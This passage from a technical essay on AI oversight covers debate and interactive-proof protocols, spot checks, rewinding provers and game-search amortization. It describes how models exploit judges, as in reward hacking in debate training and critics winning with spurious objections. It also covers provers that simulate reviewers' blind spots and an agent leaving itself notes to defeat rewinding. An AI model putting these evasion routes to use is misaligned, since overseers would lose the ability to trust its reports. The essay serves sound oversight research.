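where *η* is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. Bob's circuit has a size of order *q*2^(3*q*)*nd*²/*η*² for questions of *n* bits, and each gate can consult Alice's strategy. The factor 2^(3*q*) is 512 for three smaller claims but about a billion for ten, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

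The proof builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly adjusting his probabilities until Alice can't tell them from the true answers. Nobody could do this in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers, which may take exponential computation to find. But the finished strategy is not much larger than Alice, and it matches the truth as closely as she can check, even if the truth is very hard to compute. Training would have to find such a strategy some other way, but worst-case hardness doesn't rule that out.

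### Choosing what to check at random

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published a simpler protocol for the same kind of stable argument:

1. Alice breaks the claim into smaller claims and states an answer to each.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in those answers. If the result is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately.
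3. Otherwise, the calculation also gives a weight to each smaller claim. Bob picks one at random according to these weights, and they repeat the process on it.
4. After *d* levels, a person judges the one claim that remains.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity and is equivalent to stability. If Alice says that two thirds of the studies support her conclusion, Bob picks one of those studies at random. If her conclusion is false, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of them, so he has at least a 25% chance of picking one she is wrong about. If she relies on 50 studies out of 99, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and the sensitivity is 50.

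A false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ at 4 and five levels, that is one chance in 1,024, so about 5,000 runs would catch a false answer 99% of the time. By comparison, the full argument has about 9.5 billion endings if Alice splits each claim into 99. Li and colleagues prove that no method that treats human judgements as a black box can use fewer of them than this protocol, apart from a constant factor. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees this only on average over questions, and only if Bob adapts to Alice's strategy.

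The verdict can be predictable even though nobody can predict Bob's random choices. In the example with five levels, a false answer may survive a single run 1,023 times out of 1,024, so "Alice wins" is nearly always the right prediction. After thousands of runs, the combined verdict is nearly always correct. The theorem also assumes that the human judgement at the last level is correct, so it offers no protection against predictable human mistakes there.

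### A judge who reads 33 bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) proves that when the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge who reads only on the order of log *n* bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with polynomial-size advice.

In this method, the debaters do the judge's computation. Suppose the judge's usual procedure is an *m*-gate circuit that reads the whole debate. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, or points out that the final output is in his favour. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ *m* bits, then the values of that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit of a billion gates, the judge reads 33 bits in total.

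To prove that such a judge can't decide problems outside PSPACE/poly, Brown-Cohen and colleagues replace the judge with a look-up table. They estimate that the judge needs to read only about 20 bits for a million-bit question. Twenty bits have about a million combinations, so a table of the verdicts takes 131 kilobytes, and recording which bit the judge reads next would take a few megabytes more. Anyone with the transcript and this table could predict the verdict in about 20 steps.

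Debate's theoretical power therefore doesn't come from the judge being hard to predict. Predicting the verdict from the question alone is hard because it requires finding the best arguments, which means finding the truth. A slower or more complicated judge wouldn't enlarge the class of problems that debate can solve.

### Learning an unknown judge

Most of this theory treats the judge as known to the debaters, or lets them consult human judgement freely. In November 2026, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, asked what happens when debaters have to learn how the judge decides. In each round of their model:

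1. A question arrives.
2. One debater, the Proposer, states a yes-or-no answer.
3. The Proposer and the other debater, the Responder, exchange arguments.
4. The judge rules yes or no on the basis of the question and the arguments.

The debaters see the judge's ruling but never the true answer. They know only that the judge belongs to some class of possible judges. For each possible judge, the true answer is the one that the Proposer can defend before that judge against every reply. The Proposer makes a mistake in any round where its answer differs from the true answer for the actual judge.

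Lechner and colleagues first let the debaters cooperate. The analysis uses a tree of every action the debaters might take, each followed by the most troublesome ruling and next question. The rulings along any path must fit at least one judge in the class. The "debate learning dimension" is the largest number of mistakes such a tree can force. It equals the best limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee without randomness, and if it is infinite, they can't guarantee any limit.

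Opposed debaters can do much worse, partly because of how researchers usually score them. A Responder who faces an irrefutable argument loses whatever it says. In the worst case this happens every round, so every Responder strategy has the same worst-case score and counts as optimal, even one that always helps the Proposer. In one example, such a pair is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds on average, however many rounds they play. Lechner and colleagues instead count only the losses a debater could have avoided, which they call regret. Under this score, the same example produces at most 1.5 mistakes in total on average.

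Even regret doesn't guarantee learning. Suppose the debaters don't know the answer to one special question, but the judge always rules correctly on it, whatever they argue. There are also endless ordinary questions whose answer is always no. For each ordinary question, the Proposer must choose between two arguments, with nothing to indicate which one is irrefutable. Cooperating debaters say no to every ordinary question and learn the special answer from the judge's first ruling, so they make at most one mistake.

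An opposed Proposer can't avoid losing half of the ordinary rounds against a good Responder. If it also guesses at random whenever the special question comes up, it loses half of those rounds too. Its worst-case regret is no higher than before, so this strategy still counts as optimal. If the special question comes up every round, the Proposer is wrong half the time forever.

The example shows that a debater can get a good worst-case score without learning. It doesn't prove that opposed debaters can't learn. A Proposer that remembered the first ruling on the special question would have the same worst-case regret and make at most one mistake, and a sensible training method might well avoid the problem.

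The result about mistaken judges is more troubling. Suppose the debaters face a single question and have 4*d* possible arguments. Either the true answer is no and the judge always rules no, or the answer is yes and exactly one argument makes the judge rule yes, but the debaters don't know which. Cooperating debaters can try two arguments a round, so they know the answer after 2*d* rounds. If they alternate between answering yes and no until then, they make *d* mistakes.

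If the judge may rule wrongly in *k* rounds, an adversary can use those errors to turn the first *k* yes rulings into no. The debaters then can't dismiss an argument until they have tried it more than *k* times, and every method makes on the order of *dk* mistakes. With *d* at 10 and *k* at 100, the proof gives about 1,000 mistakes in 4,000 rounds, so the debaters are wrong in about 25% of rounds even though the judge is wrong in at most 2.5%. For any class of judges with dimension *d*, Lechner and colleagues also give a randomized method that makes at most 16*dk* mistakes on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each prediction, *k* wrong answers add only about *k* mistakes plus smaller terms.

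The keyed overseer's reversed verdicts did less damage because each verdict was direct evidence about the answer, and a student could average over many of them. In this example, only one argument can reveal the answer, and the adversary suppresses it when it matters. The judge usually rules "no" whichever answer is true, so a model can predict the rulings almost perfectly without learning the truth. The judge's mistakes have made honest reporting harder, but the judge is still easy to predict.

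Lechner and colleagues also question whether complexity classes describe AI's advantage over people. Under the extended Church–Turing thesis, an ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently imitate any physical computer. They infer that AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as everything in NP, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When an AI seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does when it predicts protein shapes, they think it has probably learned something about the distribution of cases found in nature.

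If they are right, the PSPACE theorem has little bearing on the questions an overseer would ask. An AI that has learned the distribution of those questions may also have learned which ones the judge tends to get wrong.

### Debaters that exploit the judge

Training experiments suggest that models learn this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Neither model received the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure results. When the model presented its solutions unopposed, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

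The researchers then added a critic, which was the same model rewarded for persuading the judge to reject the solution. The judge's accuracy stayed roughly steady for much longer, and the solver's accuracy no longer fell after its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left less room for useful explanation. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A debater doesn't need to simulate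 the judge's reasoning to exploit a habit such as favouring longer critiques.

Debate clearly passes only the part of test 5 about whether the overseer has the resources to do its job, since the judge has very little to do. The PSPACE theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish that debate passes tests 1 to 3. Debate fails test 4 because the proved difficulty is in finding the truth, and the judge's mistakes may still be easy to predict.

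## Interactive proofs with one prover

Debate needs two AI systems, and its guarantees depend on one of them arguing for the truth. An interactive proof needs only one, the prover, which the overseer doesn't have to trust. The overseer, here called the verifier, asks the prover a series of questions and can catch a false claim about a long computation without running the computation. This method also relies on unpredictability, but of the verifier's questions rather than its verdict.

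### Checking a sum without adding it up

*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) introduced the main tool, now called the sum-check protocol. A small example uses the formula *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*xy*, with all arithmetic done modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The prover claims that the values of *g* add up to 4 over the four cases where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. This is true, since the values are 0, 0, 1 and 3.

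1. The prover adds up the cases for *y* but leaves *x* as an unknown, *X*. It sends the result, 4*X*.
2. The verifier checks that the values at *X* = 0 and *X* = 1 add up to the claim: 0 + 4 = 4.
3. The verifier draws a random number from 0 to 96, say 5, and sends it. Since 4*X* is 20 there, the prover now has to show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 20.
4. The prover sends *g*(5, *Y*), which is 5 + 10*Y*.
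5. The verifier checks the values at 0 and 1 again: 5 + 15 = 20.
6. The verifier draws a second number, say 30, and works out *g*(5, 30) from the formula. It gets 305, or 14 modulo 97. The prover's 5 + 10*Y* gives the same value, so the verifier accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 7. It can't send 4*X*, because 0 + 4 isn't 7, so it has to send another straight line, such as 1 + 5*X*. (The verifier rejects anything but a straight line, because *g* contains no higher powers.) Two different lines agree at no more than one of the 97 possible points, so they agree at the first point drawn with probability at most 1/97. If they differ there, the prover starts the second round with another false sum to defend, and again has at most a 1/97 chance of escaping detection. The verifier therefore accepts the false claim with probability at most 2/97, or about 2%.

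With two variables, the verifier could add up the four values directly. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ cases, but the protocol takes only 100 rounds. Georgetown University's *Lecture 4* describes the general version, in which the verifier still evaluates the formula itself at only one point. The chance of error is at most the number of variables times the highest power of any variable, divided by the prime. With 100 variables, powers up to 300 and a prime near 2⁶¹, the chance is less than one in ten trillion.

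Many questions about logic can be written as sums like this. "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*. To count the ways of satisfying a list of conditions, the prover adds up the resulting formula over every way of setting the variables to 0 or 1.

### Questions drawn after the answer

If the prover had known that the verifier would draw 5, it could have cheated by sending 34 + 36*X*. The values at 0 and 1 are 34 and 70, which add to 104, or 7 modulo 97, so the first check passes. At 5 the line gives 214, or 20 modulo 97, the same value as the true line. The prover could then answer honestly in the second round, and the verifier would accept a sum of 7.

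The protection comes from the verifier drawing its number only after the prover has sent its line and can no longer change it. The limit of 2/97 therefore holds without assuming that any problem is hard, even for a prover with unlimited computing power and an enormous stored table. Unlike an overseer with a key, the verifier doesn't need a lasting secret. In sum-check it announces each draw, and Wu notes in *The sum-check protocol* that any interactive proof with private random choices can be converted into one with public choices by adding two rounds. The overseer must still draw new numbers for each question, because a model could learn reused ones in training.

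The verdict, by contrast, is easy to predict. An honest prover always passes, so a model that knows a claim is true can be sure the verifier will accept it. If the model knows the claim is false, it can predict rejection and be right at least 95 times in 97. The verifier's rare mistakes depend on draws the model can't foresee, so it can't learn a pattern in them. A model trained to get its claims accepted therefore does best by making true ones. The verifier doesn't have to be computationally irreducible for this to work, and could be a program of a few lines.

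### What proving costs

IP is the class of problems whose answers a verifier can check this way in a number of steps polynomial in the question's length. Adi Shamir used sum-check to prove that IP = PSPACE. A single untrusted prover can therefore establish everything that two debaters can, at least for problems we can write as a formula or program.

Shamir's theorem puts no limit on the prover's work. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, point out that in earlier protocols an honest prover needed more than polynomial time even for fairly easy problems. They wanted a method for someone who hands a computation to an untrusted machine, such as volunteers' computers searching radio signals for evidence of extraterrestrial life.

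Their protocol treats the computation as a circuit arranged in layers. The prover states the output, and sum-check turns this into a claim about one random point in a mathematical encoding of the layer below. They repeat this layer by layer until they reach the input, which the verifier can read. For an input of *n* bits and a circuit with *S* gates and *D* layers:

- the prover's time is polynomial in *S*;
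- the verifier's time is *n* times a polynomial in *D* and log *S*;
- the two exchange a number of bits proportional to *D*, apart from logarithmic factors.

The circuit must also be regular enough for a program with very little memory to generate it, because the verifier doesn't run long enough to read the whole circuit. The verifier accepts a false claim in one run with probability at most one half, and 20 independent runs reduce this bound to about one in a million.

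Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, state the verifier's time more tightly, as proportional to *n* + *D* apart from logarithmic factors. A process with no known shortcut can therefore still be quick to check. Running Rule 30 for 31,600 rows takes a billion updates, but each row adds only a few layers. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the verifier needs tens of thousands of steps instead of a billion. The method saves nothing on a billion successive squarings, because each squaring adds at least one layer, so verifiable delay functions need their own kind of proof.

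### When the procedure asks a person

These proofs don't carry over directly to a procedure that consults people. In the last step of sum-check, the verifier could compute *g*(5, 30) because it had a formula for *g*, even though the original question concerned only inputs of 0 and 1. If part of *g* were a person's opinion of a contract clause, nobody could say what that opinion was at the value 30.

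Theorists represent such a part as an oracle, a box that answers questions but hides its workings. A result "relativizes" if it holds whatever is in the box. The theorem about debate and PSPACE relativizes, but IP = PSPACE doesn't. Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute considers relativization essential for any interactive proof meant for AI safety.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol can have this property for every computation. To see why, suppose a procedure makes a million yes-or-no queries and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. One wrong answer changes the result, so a verifier that skipped any query could miss the error.

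### Spot checks on a fixed record

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues got around this barrier by restricting the procedures. They call a procedure *ε*-robust if its result stays the same when at most a share *ε* of the oracle's answers are wrong. They think this is a natural requirement when the oracle is a person, since people make mistakes anyway. Their simplest protocol for robust procedures works like this:

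1. The prover carries out the whole procedure and records every question to a person, with the answer.
2. It sends a short fingerprint of this record, made with a hash function. It can later reveal any single entry, but it can't change one without the verifier noticing.
3. It proves that the procedure really would ask the recorded questions and reach the claimed result, given the recorded answers.
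4. The verifier draws 2/*ε* entries at random, puts those questions to people and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

If the claimed result is false, more than a share *ε* of the recorded answers must be wrong. With *ε* at 5%, the verifier asks 40 questions, even if the procedure contains a million questions. The probability that all 40 miss the wrong answers is at most 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and repeating the check lowers it. As in sum-check, the verifier draws its questions after the prover has fixed its answers.

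Because of the fingerprint, the guarantee holds only against provers that can't break the hash function. Chen and colleagues also give versions without cryptography, but in those the verifier's running time grows with the length of the procedure.

Robustness excludes many sensible reviews. Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and the overseer approves it only if a person finds every clause sound. A single answer decides whether a contract with one bad clause passes, so the procedure isn't robust. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority. If 21 people judge each clause, a unanimous verdict stays the same when ten answers change but not when eleven do. Ten is about 0.005% of the 210,000 answers, so the verifier would have to ask about 42,000 questions, four times as many as there are clauses. A procedure can also fail to be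 robust if one early answer, such as whether a program is for medical use, determines all the later questions. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks meet the condition.

They have another protocol that needs only one question to the oracle and no robustness, but the oracle must be a polynomial of low degree. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers, and the verifier compares them at a random point. This might suit a database that someone has converted into a polynomial, but not a person, who can't answer at a random point that corresponds to no real question. In the theorem's formal definition the polynomial has one variable, so if its degree is *d*, any *d* + 1 answers are enough to work out all the others, and a person whose judgement fitted the definition would be easy to predict.

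### Rewinding the prover

An overseer who controls the computer that an AI runs on can save the AI's state and restore it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) uses this ability in place of the fingerprint. The prover works out its full record but doesn't send it. Each time the verifier wants to read an entry, it restores the prover to the state it was in just after finishing the record and asks for that entry alone. The prover has no memory of the other questions, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them.

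The main theorem also covers *ε*-robust procedures. An honest prover always passes, and a dishonest one passes in at most a third of runs, even with unlimited computing power. The verifier asks about 1.8/*ε* questions per run, or 36 when *ε* is 5%. Thirteen runs, or 468 questions in all, reduce the chance of accepting a false result to below one in a million. After the verifier has studied the procedure once in advance, its running time is roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/*ε*. The prover's work grows in proportion to the size of the computation.

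Guan and colleagues avoid cryptography partly because AI is putting the unproved assumptions behind it under growing scrutiny. They cite the AI-discovered results against the exponential-time hypothesis and an algorithm that assumes those results to attack elliptic-curve systems faster.

| Protocol | Questions to the oracle per run | What it assumes | Provers it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, no cryptography | Roughly *d*/*ε*, if the questions come in *d* successive stages | Robustness | All |
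| Chen and colleagues, fingerprint | 2/*ε* | Robustness and a secure hash function | Those that can't break the hash function |
| Chen and colleagues, polynomial oracle | 1 | A low-degree oracle and a hard problem about lattices | Those that can't solve the lattice problem |
| Guan and colleagues | About 1.8/*ε* | Robustness and control of the prover's computer | All that have no outside memory |

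They tested the protocol with an image classifier, rather than people, as the oracle. The classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels and is right 59% of the time. The procedure queries it on up to 67 million different sets of pixels from one image and takes a majority vote. The verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 questions at every procedure size, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. On the largest procedures, the prover took about 60 times as long as it takes to run the computation alone.

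The test provides little evidence about real reviews. Guan and colleagues selected 50 images for which the vote was robust, and the median share of answers that could change without affecting the result was at least 30%. They also acknowledge that for a plain majority vote, the verifier could have sampled about as many views itself, without a prover.

The guarantee fails if the prover can store information that rewinding doesn't erase. An AI agent that can write to a file or send a message might leave itself a note about which entries the verifier has already requested. Developers would have to block every such channel.

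### A verifier who makes mistakes

All of these protocols treat people's answers as correct by definition and leave the checking to an algorithm. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) instead makes a person the verifier and allows for mistakes.

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists the *J* requirements the schedule has to meet, draws one at random and checks it against the records. If the schedule has a conflict, a correct check finds it with probability at least 1/*J*. If the organizer carries out each check correctly with probability at least *c*, a faulty schedule passes each check with probability at most 1 − *c*/*J*. An evidence score starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/(1 − *c*/*J*). The organizer rejects the schedule at the first failure and accepts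 it when the score reaches 1/*δ*. Zhang and colleagues prove that a false claim is accepted with probability at most *δ*, however the AI adapts its answers. If the AI answers adequately every time, a true claim that needs *K* checks is accepted with probability at least *c*ᴷ.

With 100 requirements, *c* at 99.9% and *δ* at 5%, the organizer needs 299 random checks, and the theorem guarantees that a sound schedule passes at least 74% of the time. Checking every requirement once would take only 100 checks. With *c* at 95%, the organizer needs 314 random checks, and the guaranteed minimum probability that a sound schedule passes falls to about one in ten million.

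Random checks work much better when one error shows up in many places, as a false sum does in sum-check. To test a claimed product of two grids of numbers, a person can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such checks would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. With the same total effort, multiplying the grids out in full would accept a wrong product at most 6.2% of the time and a right one at least 94% of the time, which misses their target of 5% for wrong products. But they assumed the figures for human reliability, and if the full multiplication were half as demanding as they assumed, it would also meet their targets for both wrong and right products.

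The value of *c* also has to hold for every answer the AI might give. The theorem allows for occasional lapses of attention by the organizer, but if the AI can find a way of presenting a conflict that the organizer nearly always misreads, *c* is close to zero for that answer and the guarantee no longer holds.

### The judgements inside the procedure

In the protocols for robust procedures, the prover has to fill in every human answer before the verifier asks anyone. As in doubly-efficient debate, a real AI would mostly have to predict those answers. If it predicts each one with 99% accuracy, at least one of the verifier's 40 spot checks fails in about a third of runs, and the verifier rejects an honest prover. At 99.9% accuracy, this happens in 4% of runs. The protocols therefore work best when people's answers are easy to predict.

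An accepted proof shows only that the prover followed the procedure. Suppose reviewers always overlook a certain kind of fault. A prover that records "no fault" matches what they would say and passes every spot check, while one that knows about the fault and records it truthfully fails whenever the verifier draws that question. The rules therefore reward a human simulator, a prover that predicts what reviewers would say instead of reporting what it knows.

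The verifier's random questions pass tests 1 to 3 without any unproved assumption, and for a suitable written procedure the overseer can feasibly do the checking that test 5 requires. The verdict is predictable by design. This is harmless when the computation is purely formal, but when the procedure relies on human judgement, the verdict fails test 4 because a model can learn the mistakes people make.

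## Game search compressed into a neural network

Board games let researchers measure how much of a long deliberation a model can learn to skip. A chess or Go program deliberates by searching through moves, replies and further replies before it chooses. Researchers can train a neural network on the results of many searches, then use it to pick a move in one pass through its layers, without looking ahead. This is called amortization. The gap in playing strength between the network and the search shows how much the network failed to learn.

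### A network trained on its own search

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017. Its network looks at a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program starts with random play and improves by repeating a loop:

1. The search follows a promising line of play from the current position. It prefers moves that have scored well so far, and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.
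2. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The search uses the result to update the average score of every move on the line.
3. After 1,600 such trials, the program chooses a move, favouring those the search visited most.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's visit counts, and its estimate towards the actual winner.
5. The adjusted network guides the next round of searches.

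If the network gave a move 30% and the search then spent 1,200 of its 1,600 trials on it, training would push the network towards 75%. Apart from a term that discourages large weights, the loop minimises

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

where *v* is the network's estimate of the result, *z* is the actual result, *p* is the network's probability for a move and π is the search's. The first term rewards the network for being right about the game. The second rewards it for predicting what a slower process will choose, which is what a simulator of an overseer does.

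AlphaGo Zero's neural network shows that a shortcut can be very good and still be far worse than the process it imitates. Go players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. After 40 days of training, the full AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 and its network without search rated 3,055. Taken literally, that gap means the network would win about one game in 210,000 against the full system. But the network was only 89 points behind the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

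### Stockfish in one pass

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried the same thing with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict these evaluations. To play, the transformer predicts the evaluation of every legal move and picks the move with the highest one.

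The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It rated 2299 against other programs, while the Stockfish setting that supplied its training data rated 2713. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Memorisation can't explain its puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

Strong players who reviewed the games found that most losses to programs came from a single tactical blunder. In one game the transformer captured a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn move. In another it chose a move that Stockfish rated as bad, but one move later its evaluation matched Stockfish's, so looking slightly further ahead might have prevented the mistake.

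The network also saw only the current position, so it couldn't tell when it was about to draw by repetition. In easily won positions, it gave many moves the highest possible score and sometimes switched between ways of winning without finishing the game. A smaller version's rating fell from 2054 to 1539 at Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting places. The rules and tactics are nearly the same, which means much of its skill depended on familiar positions.

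In a smaller trial, Ruoss and colleagues varied Stockfish's search time per move and tested each network against the same setting it had learned from. The network trained at 50 milliseconds per move picked Stockfish's top move 62.2% of the time, and the one trained at 500 milliseconds did so 63.0% of the time. Searching ten times longer did not make Stockfish harder to predict, perhaps because the extra time rarely changed its choice of move.

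### Stronger networks, and stronger searches

By 2026 other networks had overtaken DeepMind's. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 191 million parameters on games from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. Their network treats each square of the board as a separate input and learns which squares are relevant to one another. With a single evaluation per move, it reached a rating of 2374, compared with 2299 for DeepMind's largest model in the same tournament. It used about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with 427 billion for DeepMind's model.

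Search still helped. Ruoss and colleagues had tested two programs in three ways each:

| Program | One evaluation per move | One evaluation for each legal move | Search with 400 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added less to the stronger network, 566 points instead of 693. It can add much more to a weak network. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one network rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points.

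These figures can be compared only within a single study. *CHSM8* (2026) rated the same DeepMind models by their results against Stockfish and put the largest at 2505, below the middle-sized one at 2584. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid calling any such network a grandmaster because almost all the evidence comes from fast online games.

A better network also improves the search. When Monroe and colleagues put their network inside Leela Chess Zero, the full program gained over 100 points, and versions of it beat Stockfish in several tournaments. An overseer could likewise use the latest predictor of its verdicts to speed up its own deliberation, then look further ahead. The overseer might stay more accurate than the predictor indefinitely, but that wouldn't make its remaining mistakes unpredictable.

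A single pass through a network doesn't always take less computation than a search. Stockfish spent about 1.5 seconds on each position, which comes to about 15 billion operations if a processor core does ten billion simple operations a second. DeepMind's largest model used nearly 30 times as many, so a penalty on total computation would have favoured running Stockfish. The model answered sooner because its chip did many operations at once. Chessformer's 7.6 billion operations would be about half of Stockfish's total. The saving is clearer when the network and the search use the same evaluator, because a search with 400 trials then needs up to 400 times as many evaluations as a single pass.

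### Long forced wins

To see where one pass fails, Miłosz and colleagues tested the Chessformer network that Leela Chess Zero had released on positions with a forced checkmate. The network had to choose a winning move at every turn. Accuracy fell steeply as the mates got longer:

| Moves to checkmate | Solved completely | Implied accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
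| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

Dividing each success rate by the one above it gives the last column, an estimate of how often the first move is correct. This estimate assumes that after a correct first move, the rest of the mate is as hard as an ordinary mate of that length. If so, small errors adding up over several moves explain only part of the decline, because the first move also becomes harder to find. Still, 75% is far better than guessing among 20 or 30 legal moves.

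In 71% of the network's failures on puzzles, the winning move was its second choice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of an earlier Leela network, argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead inside the network. Miłosz and colleagues describe related findings in which the middle layers had already computed the winning move, but the final layer replaced it with a safer-looking one. Extra layers may not help much. Ruoss and colleagues found in small trials that networks with the same number of parameters stopped improving at around 16 layers.

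Miłosz and colleagues then trained the network to win games without search, rather than to imitate a search. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on four-move mates rose from 77% to 81%, and its rating rose by roughly 12 to 17 points. It found almost none of the solutions that the original network had given a probability below about 5%. A version trained only on puzzles solved 96.8% of them, up from 93.9%, but its rating in actual play fell by 258 points. Correcting a predictor's mistakes in one kind of position can evidently make it worse in others.

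### Exchanging training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training computation let a player use about 15 times less computation per move and stay equally strong.

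Suppose the same rate applied to predicting an overseer. A model trained with 10¹⁵ steps needs a billion steps of deliberation per answer to predict the verdicts well enough. More training would then have these effects:

| Training steps | Steps per answer | Answers needed to repay the latest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1,000,000,000 | – |
| 10¹⁶ | 67,000,000 | 9.6 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 4,400,000 | 1.4 billion |
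| 10¹⁸ | 300,000 | 220 billion |

The first increase in training soon saves more computation than it uses, while the third takes 220 billion answers to do so. The developer would need about 18,000 times the original training to get prediction below the 10,000 steps that honest reporting takes in the earlier example. As before, a penalty on steps per answer wouldn't discourage this extra training.

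The table extrapolates far beyond Jones's result. He varied the search only between 1 and 512 positions per move, and training can replace search only until the search looks at a single position. At his rate, about 200 times as much training would replace a 512-position search. Training beyond that might still make the player stronger, but any further saving would have to come from a smaller or more efficient network.

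Jones was surprised that computation during play and computation in training replaced each other so easily. He had thought that improving a player's decisions took much less computation during play than in training. He concluded that the key difference is that a search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions over every position the player might meet. For the same reason, an overseer who asked a wider range of questions would presumably make prediction harder to learn.

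Larger problems also require more training. In Hex, the training needed for perfect play grew about sevenfold with each step up in board size. If that continued, a 12 × 12 board would need 343 times as much as a 9 × 9 board. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength rose considerably more slowly with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago than in Jones's data for Hex, possibly because of differences in the games or the network designs.

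### Language models that skip the steps

Language models also do more computation before answering when they write out their reasoning, because each word takes another pass through the network. A developer can try to compress this reasoning as AlphaGo Zero compressed its search, by letting a model reason at length, discarding the reasoning, and training the model on only the questions and final answers. If this works, the developer spends the computation on reasoning during training, and the model can later answer without writing it out.

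Chess gives some idea of what a language model can do without writing out its steps. Ruoss and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model trained on general text, the record of a game and asked for the next move. It reached a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. The specialised networks did much better, but this model wasn't built to play chess.

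Writing out steps doesn't guarantee better results. *CHSM8* tested C1-4B, a language model that reasons about the position in text before it moves. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, it drew 12 and won none, for a rating of about 1110. A chess transformer from the same study, which doesn't search, scored 98.6% against C1-4B. The comparison isn't entirely fair to written reasoning, because C1-4B was trained to solve chess problems, not to play whole games. The result still suggests that relevant training can matter more than extra computation when answering.

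An overseer therefore can't judge how much a model has worked out just from the length of its written reasoning. Anthropic's evidence that a model can notice grading without mentioning it supports this. A penalty on written words could make the problem worse by rewarding a model for predicting the overseer in fewer forward passes.

### The ideal predictor

Game networks show what training achieves in practice, while *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes what an ideal predictor of long computations could achieve with unlimited time to learn. The predictor gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about what a program will output. It revises these probabilities each day while a slow, separate process proves theorems one by one.

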